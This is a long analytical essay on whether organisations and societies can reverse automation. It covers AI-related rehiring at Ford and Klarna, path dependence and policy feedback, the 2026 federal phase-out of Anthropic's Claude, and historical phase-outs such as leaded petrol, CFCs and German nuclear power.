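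The veterans run mandatory weekly reviews to look for faults in a design before it reaches the factory. They also teach younger engineers and reprogram the AI tools. Meanwhile, Ford has expanded its use of AI on the assembly line, where more than 1,000 cameras in 33 plants check hoses and electrical connections (Rogelberg, 2026, *Ford on why it hired 350 ‘gray beard’ engineers*). People now have a larger part in judging designs, but Ford has not gone back to working without AI.

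Ford then rose from tenth to first among mainstream brands in a survey by the market research firm JD Power, which counts the problems that owners report in the first 90 days. Ford owners reported 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before. The veterans may have helped, but Ford had also reorganised its engineering and manufacturing and replaced about two thirds of the senior leaders there. The largest improvement was in infotainment, which Ford attributes to better software. Quality also improved across the industry that year, according to JD Power's *Porsche Ranks Highest Overall in Initial Quality* (2026).

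Recalls will be a better but slower test of the design reviews, because a fault may take years to appear. Ford issued 51 recalls between January and late June 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles. The veterans would not need to prevent many recalls to be worth their salaries. If each of the 350 veterans costs Ford $200,000 a year, together they cost $70 million, less than 2% of the $4.8 billion a year Ford was spending on recalls by mid-2024.

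### Customer service at Klarna and Commonwealth Bank

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, has also put people back alongside AI. In 2024 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said a chatbot was doing the work of 700 customer service agents, and in 2025 the company started hiring people again, according to Tom's Guide's *Ford replaced hundreds of engineers with AI*. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants you back* that Siemiatkowski acknowledged Klarna had gone too far in using the chatbot to cut costs.

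Klarna kept the chatbot, however, and by the end of 2025 estimated that the chatbot was doing the work of about 850 agents. The company had made it easier for customers to reach a person while giving the chatbot more of the work. Klarna therefore appeared to be going back to human agents only if one counted new hires rather than conversations.

Commonwealth Bank of Australia came closer to a full reversal, on a much smaller scale. In 2025 it cut 45 customer service jobs, saying a voice bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. According to Illingworth's *The Work AI Handed Back* (2026), the bank was in fact offering staff overtime and putting team leaders on the phones. It admitted its assessment had been wrong and withdrew the cuts within weeks, so it hardly had time to lose anyone's skills.

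### How common is rehiring?

Journalists call this kind of reversal an "AI boomerang". Bussewitz notes that nobody knows how common it is. Several companies have run surveys to find out, and most of these companies sell services to employers who are hiring, dismissing or reorganising staff. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) covers the surveys by Robert Half and Gartner, and SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) describes the one by SHL.

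| Company and what it sells | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Half, recruitment | 2,000 hiring managers | About 29% had rehired for roles they had cut |
| SHL, tests for assessing staff | 2,036 employed adults in the US and UK | 19% of Americans and 13% of Britons had lost a job to AI and been asked back by the same employer |
| Careerminds, support for laid-off workers | Companies that had made AI-related layoffs | 32.7% had rehired between 25% and 50% |
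| Orgvue, workforce planning software | Business leaders, in 2025 | 39% had made people redundant because of AI, and 55% of those admitted wrong decisions |
| Gartner, business research and advice | 321 customer service leaders, in 2025 | 20% had cut staff while adopting AI |

The SHL result cannot be literally true. About 160 million Americans have jobs, so 19% would be about 30 million people, nearly 150 times the 208,000 job cuts that American companies had attributed to AI by October 2026. Unannounced cuts could not explain a difference that large. Some respondents probably counted ordinary layoffs or a change in their duties.

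Robert Half's 29% is more believable as a share of companies that had made AI-related cuts than as a share of all the companies surveyed, which is how TechSpot presents it. If Gartner's customer service departments are typical, only 20% of companies had cut staff, so 29% cannot have refilled jobs they had cut. Illingworth quotes Robert Half's figure differently, as 32% of American hiring managers.

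News articles also mix these results with forecasts. Forrester, another research firm, predicted in late 2025 that employers would quietly reverse about half of the layoffs they attributed to AI. Gartner expects that by 2029 employers will need to rehire 30% of the people they replaced with AI. These forecasts may turn out to be right, but they aren't evidence of what companies have already done.

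The surveys do support the weaker conclusion that some employers have rehired after cutting jobs because of AI. In Robert Half's survey, around 40% of managers said AI could not replace what staff knew about the organisation, and 38% said they had underestimated the need for people to check quality. These answers fit Ford's account, although Robert Half is a recruitment firm and has a commercial interest in publishing them.

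### What made going back possible

Tesla and Commonwealth Bank could act within weeks because they still employed people who knew the work. Ford had to look outside the company, but its suppliers employed engineers with similar experience. The Finnish accountants who had come to rely on their software needed about two years.

People who have left may be willing to return, but on different terms. In SHL's survey, 51% of the workers asked back wanted a substantial pay rise and 42% wanted assurances about their future security. Only 8% of those replaced by AI said they would refuse under any circumstances. If an employer dismissed someone who earned $50,000 and must now offer $60,000, it will rehire them only when the AI's mistakes are costly enough to justify the extra $10,000. Higher pay demands can therefore produce hysteresis even when nobody has lost any skill.

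Putting people back also depends on who has the authority to decide. Kawai could stop a robot line himself, and Musk could throw out a conveyor system his own company had bought, but a benefit office may have to wait for the legislature to act.

A company also has to notice that something is wrong. Tesla counted its cars every week, and anyone who inspected the Land Cruiser's welds could see they were too wide. Ford's problem was harder to spot, because a design fault that an experienced engineer would have caught may not lead to a recall until years after she has retired. Mistakes in much of the work that organisations now give to AI are similarly hard to spot. A wrongly refused benefit claim, for example, may come to light only if the claimant appeals.

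### Will the people stay?

In the same letter to shareholders, Tesla described its return to manual work as temporary and said it was working "to eventually have full automation take back over". CleanTechnica (2018) reported that Tesla planned to use its semi-automated battery line only until a new automated one was ready.

Even Toyota's returns to manual work can end in more automation. In 2008 its Kamigo plant started using robots to attach pistons to connecting rods. It then went back to hand assembly because Toyota was opening engine plants abroad that lacked skilled maintenance staff. Workers designed tools that made hand assembly two or three times as efficient, and Toyota used the new layout around the world. In January 2025 robots took over the whole job at Kamigo, replacing all three operators. Toyota Times' *How Automation, Digitalization & Diversity Drive the Kamigo Plant's Evolution*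 (2025) explains that the robots copy details of the hand work, such as a slight tilt when picking up a part.

When a company brings people back because an AI system makes too many mistakes, a better model removes the reason to keep them. Suppose a customer service call costs $6 with a person and $1 with a chatbot, and each mishandled call costs the company another $50. If people mishandle 4% of calls and the chatbot mishandles 15%, a call costs $8 on average with a person and $8.50 with the chatbot, so the company hires people. Once the chatbot mishandles fewer than 14% of calls, the company saves money by letting them go again.

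Rosenholtz suspects that Ford's veterans are training their own replacements. They may be, since part of their job is to improve the AI tools, but they are also training younger engineers. The younger engineers matter more if Ford ever needs to put people back in place of machines again. Ford could find experienced people in 2023 because carmakers and their suppliers had spent decades training them, and most of those people will have retired by the 2040s.

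Some employers are still recruiting beginners. IBM says its AI system answers 94% of employees' questions to the personnel department, yet it announced in February 2026 that it would triple its entry-level hiring in the United States. According to Illingworth, its head of personnel said the hiring included jobs "that we're being told AI can do". If those recruits learn to do the work themselves, IBM will have people to fall back on, but it will also have to compete with companies that saved money by not hiring beginners.

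### The companies that don't make the news

Ford's managers told reporters about the veteran engineers on 24 June 2026, the day before JD Power ranked the brand first. They might have kept quiet if Ford had come tenth again, because companies have little reason to publicise bringing people back when it has not worked.

Companies may also bring people back without announcing it. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that managers prefer to reverse cuts quietly because shareholders may have welcomed them. The true number of reversals could therefore be much higher than the number reported in the news.

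Failed attempts to bring people back are even harder to see from outside, because a company that cannot rebuild a team may instead buy the service from a competitor, drop the product or accept worse results. Companies that are happy with their AI systems have no reason to bring people back, so they don't appear among the reversals either.

News coverage could make going back look much easier than it is if journalists hear about fewer of the failures than the successes. Suppose 1,000 companies automate the same job and 100 of them later try to bring people back. Sixty succeed and 40 fail. If journalists hear about a third of the successes and none of the failures, they will write 20 stories about companies that rehired, and readers will see no failures when the actual failure rate was 40%. To find the real rate, researchers would have to list the companies that automated a job in a given year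 and follow all of them, including any that later closed.

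## How do institutions and politics come to depend on automation?

A public agency that wants to put people back in place of machines usually needs other institutions to agree, while a company's managers can decide this themselves. Those institutions may have set budgets, written laws and signed contracts on the assumption that the machines will stay. Economists and political scientists were studying this kind of dependence decades before modern AI, mostly under the name "path dependence".

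### Why an early lead can last

In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985), the economic historian Paul David asked why keyboards still use a layout from the 1870s. Typists learned QWERTY because offices had QWERTY machines, and offices bought those machines because typists knew the layout. After a few decades, nobody could gain by switching alone, even to a layout that David believed was faster.

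*Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) models the general case. A technology has increasing returns if it becomes more valuable as more people adopt it. In one example, technology A is worth 10 to its first user and gains 1 with every ten adoptions, while B starts at 4 and gains 3. The first user picks A, and so does everyone after her. After 100 adoptions A is worth 20, although B would have been worth 34 if the same people had chosen it. Anyone who switches to B now gets only 4, because nobody else uses it.

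AI suppliers have increasing returns for similar reasons. A supplier with many government customers can spread its development costs across them, other software connects to its product, and new buyers choose it because they expect it to last. When benefit offices switch from caseworkers to software, they therefore make the software more attractive to the remaining offices and leave the colleges that train caseworkers with fewer students.

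### Lock-in or a sensible choice?

Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, disputed David's main example, the QWERTY keyboard. The claim that the rival Dvorak keyboard was much faster rested largely on a wartime US Navy study, and August Dvorak, who had patented the layout, was then the Navy's expert on such studies. In a 1956 government experiment, ten typists needed more than 25 days of practice on Dvorak, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. QWERTY may have survived because it was good enough.

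In *Path Dependence, Lock-in, and History* (1995), Liebowitz and Margolis argued that history often shapes an outcome without making it inefficient. People may also regret a choice that was reasonable given what they knew. A market has failed only if people could have known of a better alternative that was worth the cost of switching, but didn't switch. Liebowitz and Margolis doubted that this happens often, because somebody could usually make money by organising the switch. A keyboard manufacturer, for example, could offer free retraining.

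An institution can judge whether keeping an automated system is a sensible choice or a trap by comparing the gain from switching back with the full cost of doing so. Suppose a benefit office decides 100,000 claims a year. With software, each claim costs the office $4 on average and causes $8 of harm to claimants through mistakes. With caseworkers, each would cost $9 and cause $1 of harm. Switching back would therefore save society $2 a claim, or $200,000 a year. If rebuilding the team of caseworkers costs $10 million, the office should probably keep the software, even if it would choose caseworkers when starting afresh. If rebuilding costs $400,000, it would pay for itself in two years, so if the office still keeps the software, the reason must be something other than efficiency.

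The obstacle in this example is that the office would have to spend an extra $500,000 a year, while the $700,000 benefit would go to claimants. No entrepreneur can buy the office, bring back the caseworkers and keep part of the gain, so the argument from profit is much weaker for governments than for keyboards.

### How policies create their own defenders

Paul Pierson (2000) made a similar point in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*. Prices and competitors can expose a bad choice in a market, but in politics it is often unclear what is working. Political institutions are also designed to be hard to change, politicians rarely plan far beyond the next election, and people who hold power can use it to change the rules in their favour.

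*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) describes policy feedback, the process by which a policy changes the politics around it. A policy gives some groups money and a reason to organise. It also affects what people notice. When software decides benefit claims, a claimant who is paid the next day knows that the system is fast, but one who is wrongly refused may believe she didn't qualify. The system's supporters may therefore be easier to organise than its victims.

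The longer a policy has existed, the harder it can be to cut, as pensions show. Pierson's *Dismantling the Welfare State?* (1994) compared Margaret Thatcher's and Ronald Reagan's attempts to cut them. Britain's state earnings-related pension began only in 1978, so few people depended on it, and Thatcher's government cut it heavily in 1986. American pensioners had relied on Social Security for decades, and when Reagan proposed cuts in 1981, the Senate rejected the idea 96 to 0. An automated benefit service might similarly be easy to withdraw after one year but very hard after twenty, even if the office kept all its caseworkers.

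### Budgets, laws and caseloads

Governments often spend the savings from automation before they know whether the system works. Australia's 2015 budget counted on well over A$1 billion from Robodebt, so a minister who stopped the scheme would have had to find that money elsewhere. Abolishing posts has a similar effect, because once a salary is out of the budget, the agency needs new money and new approval to hire anyone, even to replace someone it dismissed.

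Laws can also change to suit machines. Since 2018 Danish ministries have had to check that new laws are "digital-ready", which includes using simple rules and objective criteria that a computer can apply. Simple rules help caseworkers too, so this need not prevent a return to human administration. Returning is harder when a law relies on something only a computer can do at scale, such as recalculating everyone's benefit each month from several databases.

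An agency that automates may also take on more work than people could do. Before Robodebt, Australian officials looked into about 20,000 possible overpayments a year. The automated system started up to 20,000 a week. If one official can handle 200 cases a year, the old caseload needed 100 officials, and the new one would need more than 5,000 at its peak rate. Australia could drop most of the cases instead of hiring those officials, but an office that pays benefits could not drop its cases that way.

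Contracts tie an agency to one supplier. The supplier may store records in a format that only its own software can read, or charge a high price for exporting them. Software that many organisations connect to, such as the Post Office's Horizon, is even harder to replace. An agency that uses an AI model may also have written hundreds of prompts and automated procedures that depend on how that model behaves.

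### Who gains when AI stays

Suppliers have the most obvious interest in keeping an AI system. If a contract is worth $10 million to its supplier and costs each of two million taxpayers $5, the supplier will lobby to keep it and hardly any taxpayer will object. The agency may also want to keep the system if it has already spent the savings. Users who like the service can be more persuasive than either, since they vote and have no contract to protect.

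Investors, pension savers and regions with data centres have a different kind of interest, because their gains depend on overall demand for AI. By late 2025 the seven largest American technology companies made up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so millions of people with pensions in index funds had a stake in AI without choosing it. Loudoun County in Virginia, which has the world's largest cluster of data centres, collects hundreds of millions of dollars a year in tax from them. These groups would not notice if one benefit office went back to caseworkers, and would have reason to object only if so many organisations did so that demand for AI fell.

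### Money in the 2026 elections

AI companies and their investors have also organised to influence elections. Their largest group is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited sums on American elections but may not give money to candidates. It started in August 2025 and raised $125 million that year, mainly from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife. Such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). Public First, a rival network that supports regulation, received $20 million from Anthropic.

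The two networks spent $50.7 million in the 2026 primaries, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026), as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Of this, they spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost the Democratic primary in June.

Leading the Future was more cautious in the general election, on which it had spent $7.4 million by 26 October. Bot Mutiny reports that only 5% of the direct spending by AI super PACs had gone to closely contested races. Most of the Republicans these super PACs backed lost, including their biggest bet, a candidate in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but candidates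 lose for many reasons, and lawmakers who saw what happened to Bores may still hesitate to propose a bill.

This spending is good evidence that AI has created an organised political interest. It is weaker evidence that the interest can prevent a return to human work, because the networks fought mainly over how to regulate AI companies. A law requiring a caseworker to decide every benefit claim might attract the same opposition, but nobody has yet tested this in an election.

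### The order to stop using Claude

In 2026 the US government tried to remove an AI system it had come to rely on. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and until early 2026 Claude was the only AI model approved for classified work, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The Department of Defense demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused.

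On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave the Pentagon and others in its position six months to phase it out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he formally designated it a supply-chain risk. Two days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days, until 1 September, to remove Anthropic's products.

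| Who | What the government ordered | Deadline | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian agencies | Stop using Claude | Immediately | Many cut access within days, before a court suspended the order in March |
| The Pentagon | Remove Claude from all systems | About six months | Finished about a month late |
| Military contractors | End all business with Anthropic | Immediately | Some began looking for alternatives, before the same court suspended the order |

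Civilian agencies quickly stopped using Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says that the government's personnel office blocked Claude on the day of the announcement and that the State Department told staff to cancel everything "ASAP". Treasury staff lost access within about a week. Some other agencies only suspended their use. On 26 March the court blocked the president's and Hegseth's orders while the case continued, and in August it ruled that they were unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism. The court left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

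Anthropic lost a separate challenge, under a different law, to a second designation. In April, a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend that designation, and in September it upheld it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

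#### Why the Pentagon took longer

Before the order, a senior official told Axios that competing models were "just behind" for specialised government work (*Pentagon threatens Anthropic punishment*, 2026). After the order, users resisted the change. A Reuters report in Air Force Times (2026) describes Pentagon staff delaying the switch because they were still building automated procedures with Claude. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to move slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle. Contractors had to decide whether to remove Claude permanently or in a way that let them restore it quickly. Policy feedback would predict this resistance, which appeared within weeks of the order among people with strong reasons to obey it.

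The technical work also went beyond replacing one model with another. Maven, Palantir's system for analysing intelligence and selecting targets, contained many prompts and procedures that developers had built with Claude. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that the models were simple to swap, but the magazine found that the hard part was reworking what people had built around them. One contractor warned Air Force Times that certifying replacement systems for military use could take 12 to 18 months.

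The switch took much less time. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on 10 September that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other suppliers' models and that Maven had moved "months ago". *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), citing a BBC story, reports that the Pentagon had stopped using Claude by early October. The delay occurred because Claude was used in several systems.

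Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the switch from Claude had no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar sells the system in question and Michael had argued for dropping Claude, so both had reason to describe the change as easy. It was not easy everywhere, since parts of the National Security Agency lost access in June to Mythos 5, a more advanced Anthropic model (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*). Even so, the Pentagon, which had a great deal of money, several competing suppliers and orders from the president, replaced a deeply embedded model in a little over seven months.

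#### A new supplier, the same dependence

The Pentagon replaced Claude with models from OpenAI, Google, xAI and others rather than returning the work to people. It came closest to doing that in March, when some staff went back to searching large sets of data by hand in Microsoft Excel.

A real return to planning without AI would have been much harder. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person can now do it with AI in four hours. If he is right, planning 1,000 strikes a day without AI would require a new team of 50 to start each day, with 700 people at work by the end of the second week. The military could instead carry out fewer strikes, but commanders who had fought at the faster pace would probably see that as a defeat.

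Michael concluded that the Pentagon's mistake was relying on one model, and that it needed several. Using several models is sensible protection against a dispute with a supplier, but it may make a return to human staff less likely. If another model can always take over, staff will never have to practise the work because one company fails.

### People who organise against automation

Automation creates opponents as well as supporters. Dockworkers on the American east and Gulf coasts went on strike for three days in October 2024, and their union then won a contract that bars fully automated port equipment until 2030. Professions can lobby for laws instead. California's doctors sponsored a state law, in force since January 2025, that allows health insurers to refuse treatment as medically unnecessary only if a doctor or other qualified professional makes the decision.

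In August 2020, English school pupils forced the government to return to human judgement in grading within four days. The pandemic had cancelled that year's exams, so teachers estimated each pupil's grades, and the exam regulator, Ofqual, adjusted them with an algorithm that used each school's past results. On 13 August pupils learned that the algorithm had lowered nearly 40% of A-level grades, which decide university places. They protested outside government offices, and on 17 August the government gave them their teachers' grades wherever these were higher. The reversal raised the share of top grades from about a quarter to well over a third, and universities had to find thousands of extra places.

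The pupils had advantages that most people harmed by automation lack. They all received their results on the same morning and soon learned what grades their teachers had given them, so they could see what the algorithm had done. Robodebt's victims received their letters separately over several years. Teachers had also already graded every pupil, so the government had grades it could use instead. No budget or law yet depended on the algorithm, which the government had used only once.

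Opposition like this is easier to organise early. The dockworkers could strike because the ports still needed them. Caseworkers whom a benefit office dismissed ten years ago cannot strike, because they have since retired or found other jobs.

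## Do societies give up technologies they depend on?

Governments have ended the use of technologies that nearly everyone relied on and that powerful companies defended. These cases are the strongest evidence that widespread use alone does not make a technology irreversible.

### Leaded petrol and CFCs

In the 1920s, oil companies began adding a lead compound to petrol because it was a cheap way to stop engines knocking. The compound was eventually added to almost all petrol worldwide, according to IISD, a research institute. Our World in Data dates the first clinical studies of its harm to 1969. Japan was the first country to ban leaded petrol completely, in 1986, and Algeria was the last, in 2021, so it took 52 years from those first studies for every country to ban it.

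Individual countries could move much faster. From 1975 most new American cars had catalytic converters, which lead ruins, so filling stations had to sell unleaded petrol as well. In 1985 the US government ordered refiners to cut the lead in leaded petrol by about 90% in less than a year. It expected this to cost roughly $500 million a year, much less than the savings on health care and car repairs. Poorer countries followed, and most of Africa had switched by 2006, according to Fuels & Lubes' *UNEP partnership announces end of lead use in gasoline*.

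The UN Environment Programme estimates that the end of leaded petrol prevents 1.2 million premature deaths a year (DW, *Last country halts the sale of leaded petrol*, 2021) and saves $2.45 trillion a year (Lai, *Era of Leaded Petrol Officially Over as UN Declares Milestone Victory*, 2021). Even a tenth of that saving would far exceed what refiners had to spend. The main losers were the companies that made the lead additive. One of them, Innospec, admitted in 2010 that it had bribed officials in Iraq and Indonesia to keep buying it.

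Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were the standard gases in refrigerators, air conditioners and many spray cans, and factories made about a million tonnes a year in the late 1980s. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the layer over Antarctica. Two years later countries signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required them only to halve their use of CFCs. Governments tightened the treaty as companies developed substitutes. Rich countries stopped nearly all production by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

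The Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed outside it, so a country gained little by refusing to join. It also set up a fund that has given developing countries more than $4 billion to replace CFCs and similar chemicals. People with old refrigerators and car air conditioners had to pay more for repairs. DuPont, the largest producer, profited from the change because it could sell the substitutes. Many of these turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, and in 2016 governments agreed to cut their use too.

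Rich countries stopped making CFCs nine years after signing the Montreal Protocol, but scientists don't expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover from the damage until about 2066.

### Sweden changes sides

Until 1967 Swedes drove on the left, although people in Norway and Finland drove on the right and most Swedish cars had the steering wheel on the left. No driver could gain by switching alone. In a 1955 referendum, 83% of voters chose to stay on the left, but parliament decided in 1963 to switch to the right anyway.

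At 5 a.m. on 3 September 1967, Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Workers had prepared about 360,000 road signs, and bus companies had rebuilt or replaced thousands of buses whose doors would have opened into traffic. The change cost about 600 million kronor, or $120 million at the time, which vehicle owners paid through a temporary tax. Stockholm scrapped most of its trams rather than adapt them. Accidents fell at first because people drove cautiously, then returned to their usual level.

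Sweden's switch to driving on the right shows that a government can make a whole country change a habit that no one could safely change on their own, even when most voters object. But Swedish drivers could learn the new rule in minutes. If every benefit office in a region had to go back to using caseworkers on the same day, the colleges that train caseworkers would need thousands of places at once.

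### Germany's nuclear exit

From 1961 onwards, 37 reactors supplied up to 30% of Germany's electricity, according to DW. In 2000 the government agreed with the power companies to phase them out. It extended the reactors' lives in 2010, then reversed the extension after the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011. Eight reactors closed that year and the last three in April 2023. In 2021 the government agreed to pay the companies about €2.4 billion in compensation.

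The public lost more than the companies did. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2022), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, used hourly power plant data to estimate what would have happened without the closures that followed Fukushima. They found that coal and imports replaced most of the lost electricity, at a cost to society of between €3 billion and €8 billion a year. More than half of this came from deaths caused by air pollution. The figure covers the early years, when Germany had less wind and solar power, so it probably overstates the cost of the later closures. The benefit of avoiding a nuclear accident is very hard to price.

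Other countries can still stop a phase-out before it is complete. Spain had planned to close its reactors, which supplied about a fifth of its electricity, but conservative parties that favour nuclear power won the general election in late November 2026, according to Heatmap News' *Europe’s Tilt Back Toward Nuclear Is Almost Complete* (2026).

### Did Japan give up the gun?

The best-known story of a society going back to an older technology comes from Noel Perrin's *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Portuguese traders brought guns to Japan in 1543, and by 1575 armies were using them by the thousand. Perrin argued that Japan then had more guns than any European country, but went back to the sword over the following century under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled from 1603. The shoguns restricted gunmaking to a few towns and ordered few guns. Perrin wrote that the samurai disliked a weapon that let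 a farmer kill a trained swordsman, and that Japan could do without it because the islands were hard to invade. The gunsmiths lost most of their trade, but there is no useful figure for the total cost.

Historians object that Japan never gave up its guns. *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* (David Howell, 2009) describes farmers who kept many guns to protect crops from wild animals. Regional lords also kept guns in their armouries. Japan fought no major war for two centuries after 1638, so it had little reason to buy more guns or improve them. Its rulers started rearming within a few years of American warships arriving in 1853.

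The story is therefore weak evidence that a country can renounce a useful weapon, and better evidence that it can let one stagnate while it has no serious enemies.

### What helps a phase-out succeed

Researchers call the deliberate ending of a technology "exnovation". Heyen, Hermwille and Wehnert argue in *Out of the Comfort Zone!* (2017) that supporting new technologies isn't enough to remove old ones, so governments also have to end the old ones. Turnheim and Geels studied the history of British coal in *Regime Destabilisation as the Flipside of Energy Transitions* (2012) and found that the industry declined as economic and political pressures built up and its commitment to coal weakened.

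Case studies point to several conditions that help: a substitute, a small number of producers, visible harm, compensation for the losers and international agreement.

| | Substitute | Few producers | Visible harm | Compensation | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaded petrol | Unleaded petrol | Yes, of the additive | Mainly in blood tests | Little | UN campaign without a treaty |
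| CFCs | Other gases | Yes | Ozone hole | For developing countries | Treaty |
| Driving on the left | The other side of the road | Not relevant | Little | None, and drivers paid | None, but the neighbours drove on the right |
| German nuclear power | Coal, imports, then more renewables | Four companies | An accident abroad | For the companies | None |

All four technologies had a substitute, but only CFCs clearly met every condition. Developing countries stopped making CFCs 14 years after rich countries did, while 35 years passed between the first and last national bans on leaded petrol. This suggests that a treaty and money speed up a phase-out, but two cases are too few to prove it.

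Researchers also tend to study phase-outs that happened. Asbestos has good substitutes, comes from a few countries and causes a well-known cancer, yet the world still mines more than a million tonnes a year. These conditions make a phase-out easier but don't guarantee one.

The larger problem with taking comfort from these cases is that people hardly had to give anything up. Cars still ran without lead, and refrigerators still worked without CFCs. A government that bans one AI model and buys a safer one would be doing something similar, as the Pentagon did when it replaced Claude. Handing the work back to people would be more like the return to paper ballots. Reopening a closed nuclear reactor is a harder test, because a country needs the same machine, a licence and people who can run it.

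### Bringing back closed reactors

The Palisades reactor in Michigan closed in May 2022, and its owner transferred it to Holtec, which planned to dismantle it. Workers removed the fuel within weeks, but Holtec soon decided to restart the plant instead. It had to restore the plant's permission to operate, put its parts back in working order and make any upgrades the regulator required, according to NRC's *Palisades Nuclear Plant*.

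Even a short period of neglect was expensive. Power Technology's *Holtec's Michigan nuclear plant set for restart* reports that the steam generators at the Palisades plant needed repairs because nobody followed standard maintenance procedures during the shutdown. Holtec once expected to restart the plant in October 2025, according to Utility Dive. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that by the end of November 2026 Holtec had loaded the fuel but had not started the reactor.

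The federal government has guaranteed a loan of up to $1.52 billion to restart the Palisades nuclear plant (U.S. Department of Energy, *DOE Approves Sixth Loan Disbursement to Restart the Palisades Nuclear Plant*, 2025). Two electricity cooperatives were to receive about $1.3 billion to offset the cost of buying the plant's power, according to Utility Dive.

Two other closed American reactors are also being restarted. Constellation closed a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 2019 and plans to reopen it in 2027 as the Crane Clean Energy Center. A $1 billion federal loan covers part of the cost (World Nuclear News, *NRC completes environmental review of Crane restart*, 2026). Constellation also needed permission to transfer grid connection rights from another power plant (World Nuclear News, *NRC and FERC boosts for Crane Clean Energy Center project*, 2026). The other reactor,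 Duane Arnold in Iowa, closed in 2020 (Walton, *NextEra secures $1.9B DOE loan for Duane Arnold nuclear restart*, 2026). Data centres, many of them built for AI, are driving the demand for its electricity.

Japan has restarted many more reactors, but their owners had never given them up. After Fukushima, Japan eventually shut down its entire fleet. By the end of 2024 it had restarted 14 reactors, including Onagawa 2, which had been idle for 13 years and needed about ¥570 billion (nearly $4 billion) of safety work. The companies had kept these plants maintained and staffed even though the plants earned nothing. Owners chose to decommission more than twenty other Japanese reactors, and none of those has restarted.

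### When is it too late to restart a reactor?

In March 2026 Chancellor Friedrich Merz called Germany's nuclear exit "irreversible" and said he regretted it (Brussels Signal, *Merz says Germany’s nuclear phaseout ‘irreversible’ but experts disagree*, 2026). Three months later, former managers of German nuclear plants wrote to him that the recently closed reactors could run again. They relied on a report by the Radiant Energy Group and a German pro-nuclear association, which concluded that up to 14 reactors could return (World Nuclear News, *Former managers call for restart of German nuclear power plants*, 2026).

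The far-right AfD party has asked for an expert commission to examine the question. The Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Umwelt, Klimaschutz, Naturschutz und nukleare Sicherheit* (2026) records that the other parties on the environment committee voted against the request in May. The AfD cited an industry association's estimate of about three years and €1 billion to €3 billion for each of the most recently closed plants, and Radiant's estimate of about €18 billion for 12 gigawatts. The Greens dismissed both estimates as lobbyists' numbers.

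Radiant's figure, which comes to €1.5 billion per gigawatt, does look optimistic, because the loans alone come to about $1.9 billion per gigawatt for Palisades and about $3 billion for the smaller Iowa plant. German workers have also dismantled far more than was dismantled at the American plants. At Isar 2, one of the last three reactors to close, they have removed all four main coolant pumps and the pipes that carried steam to the turbine, according to the environment ministry's paper against restarts, *Argumente gegen eine Wiederinbetriebnahme der abgeschalteten Atomkraftwerke* (BMUV). The operator still had about 220 full-time employees there, according to a Bavarian government reply published by the Social Democrats in the state parliament (BayernSPD-Landtagsfraktion).

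The ministry argues that each step of dismantling makes restoration harder, and that after a certain stage a rebuilt reactor would probably count legally as a new one, which Germany forbids. It does not say which stage, but the clearest candidate is when workers start cutting up the reactor pressure vessel, the thick steel container that holds the fuel. Operators replace pumps and even steam generators during a reactor's life, but they treat the vessel as irreplaceable. Without it, a restart would cost nearly as much and take nearly as long as building a new plant on the same site.

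This makes dismantling the vessel a rare point of no return with a date, which an owner can look up in a work schedule. Social Democrats on the committee said in May that workers were already dismantling the vessels at some German plants and would soon start at others. Radiant's report puts the limit later and says that even heavily dismantled plants could still be restarted at any time in the next several years. That depends on how much money and time somebody is willing to spend, but dismantling the vessel still raises the cost of a restart more than any other single step.

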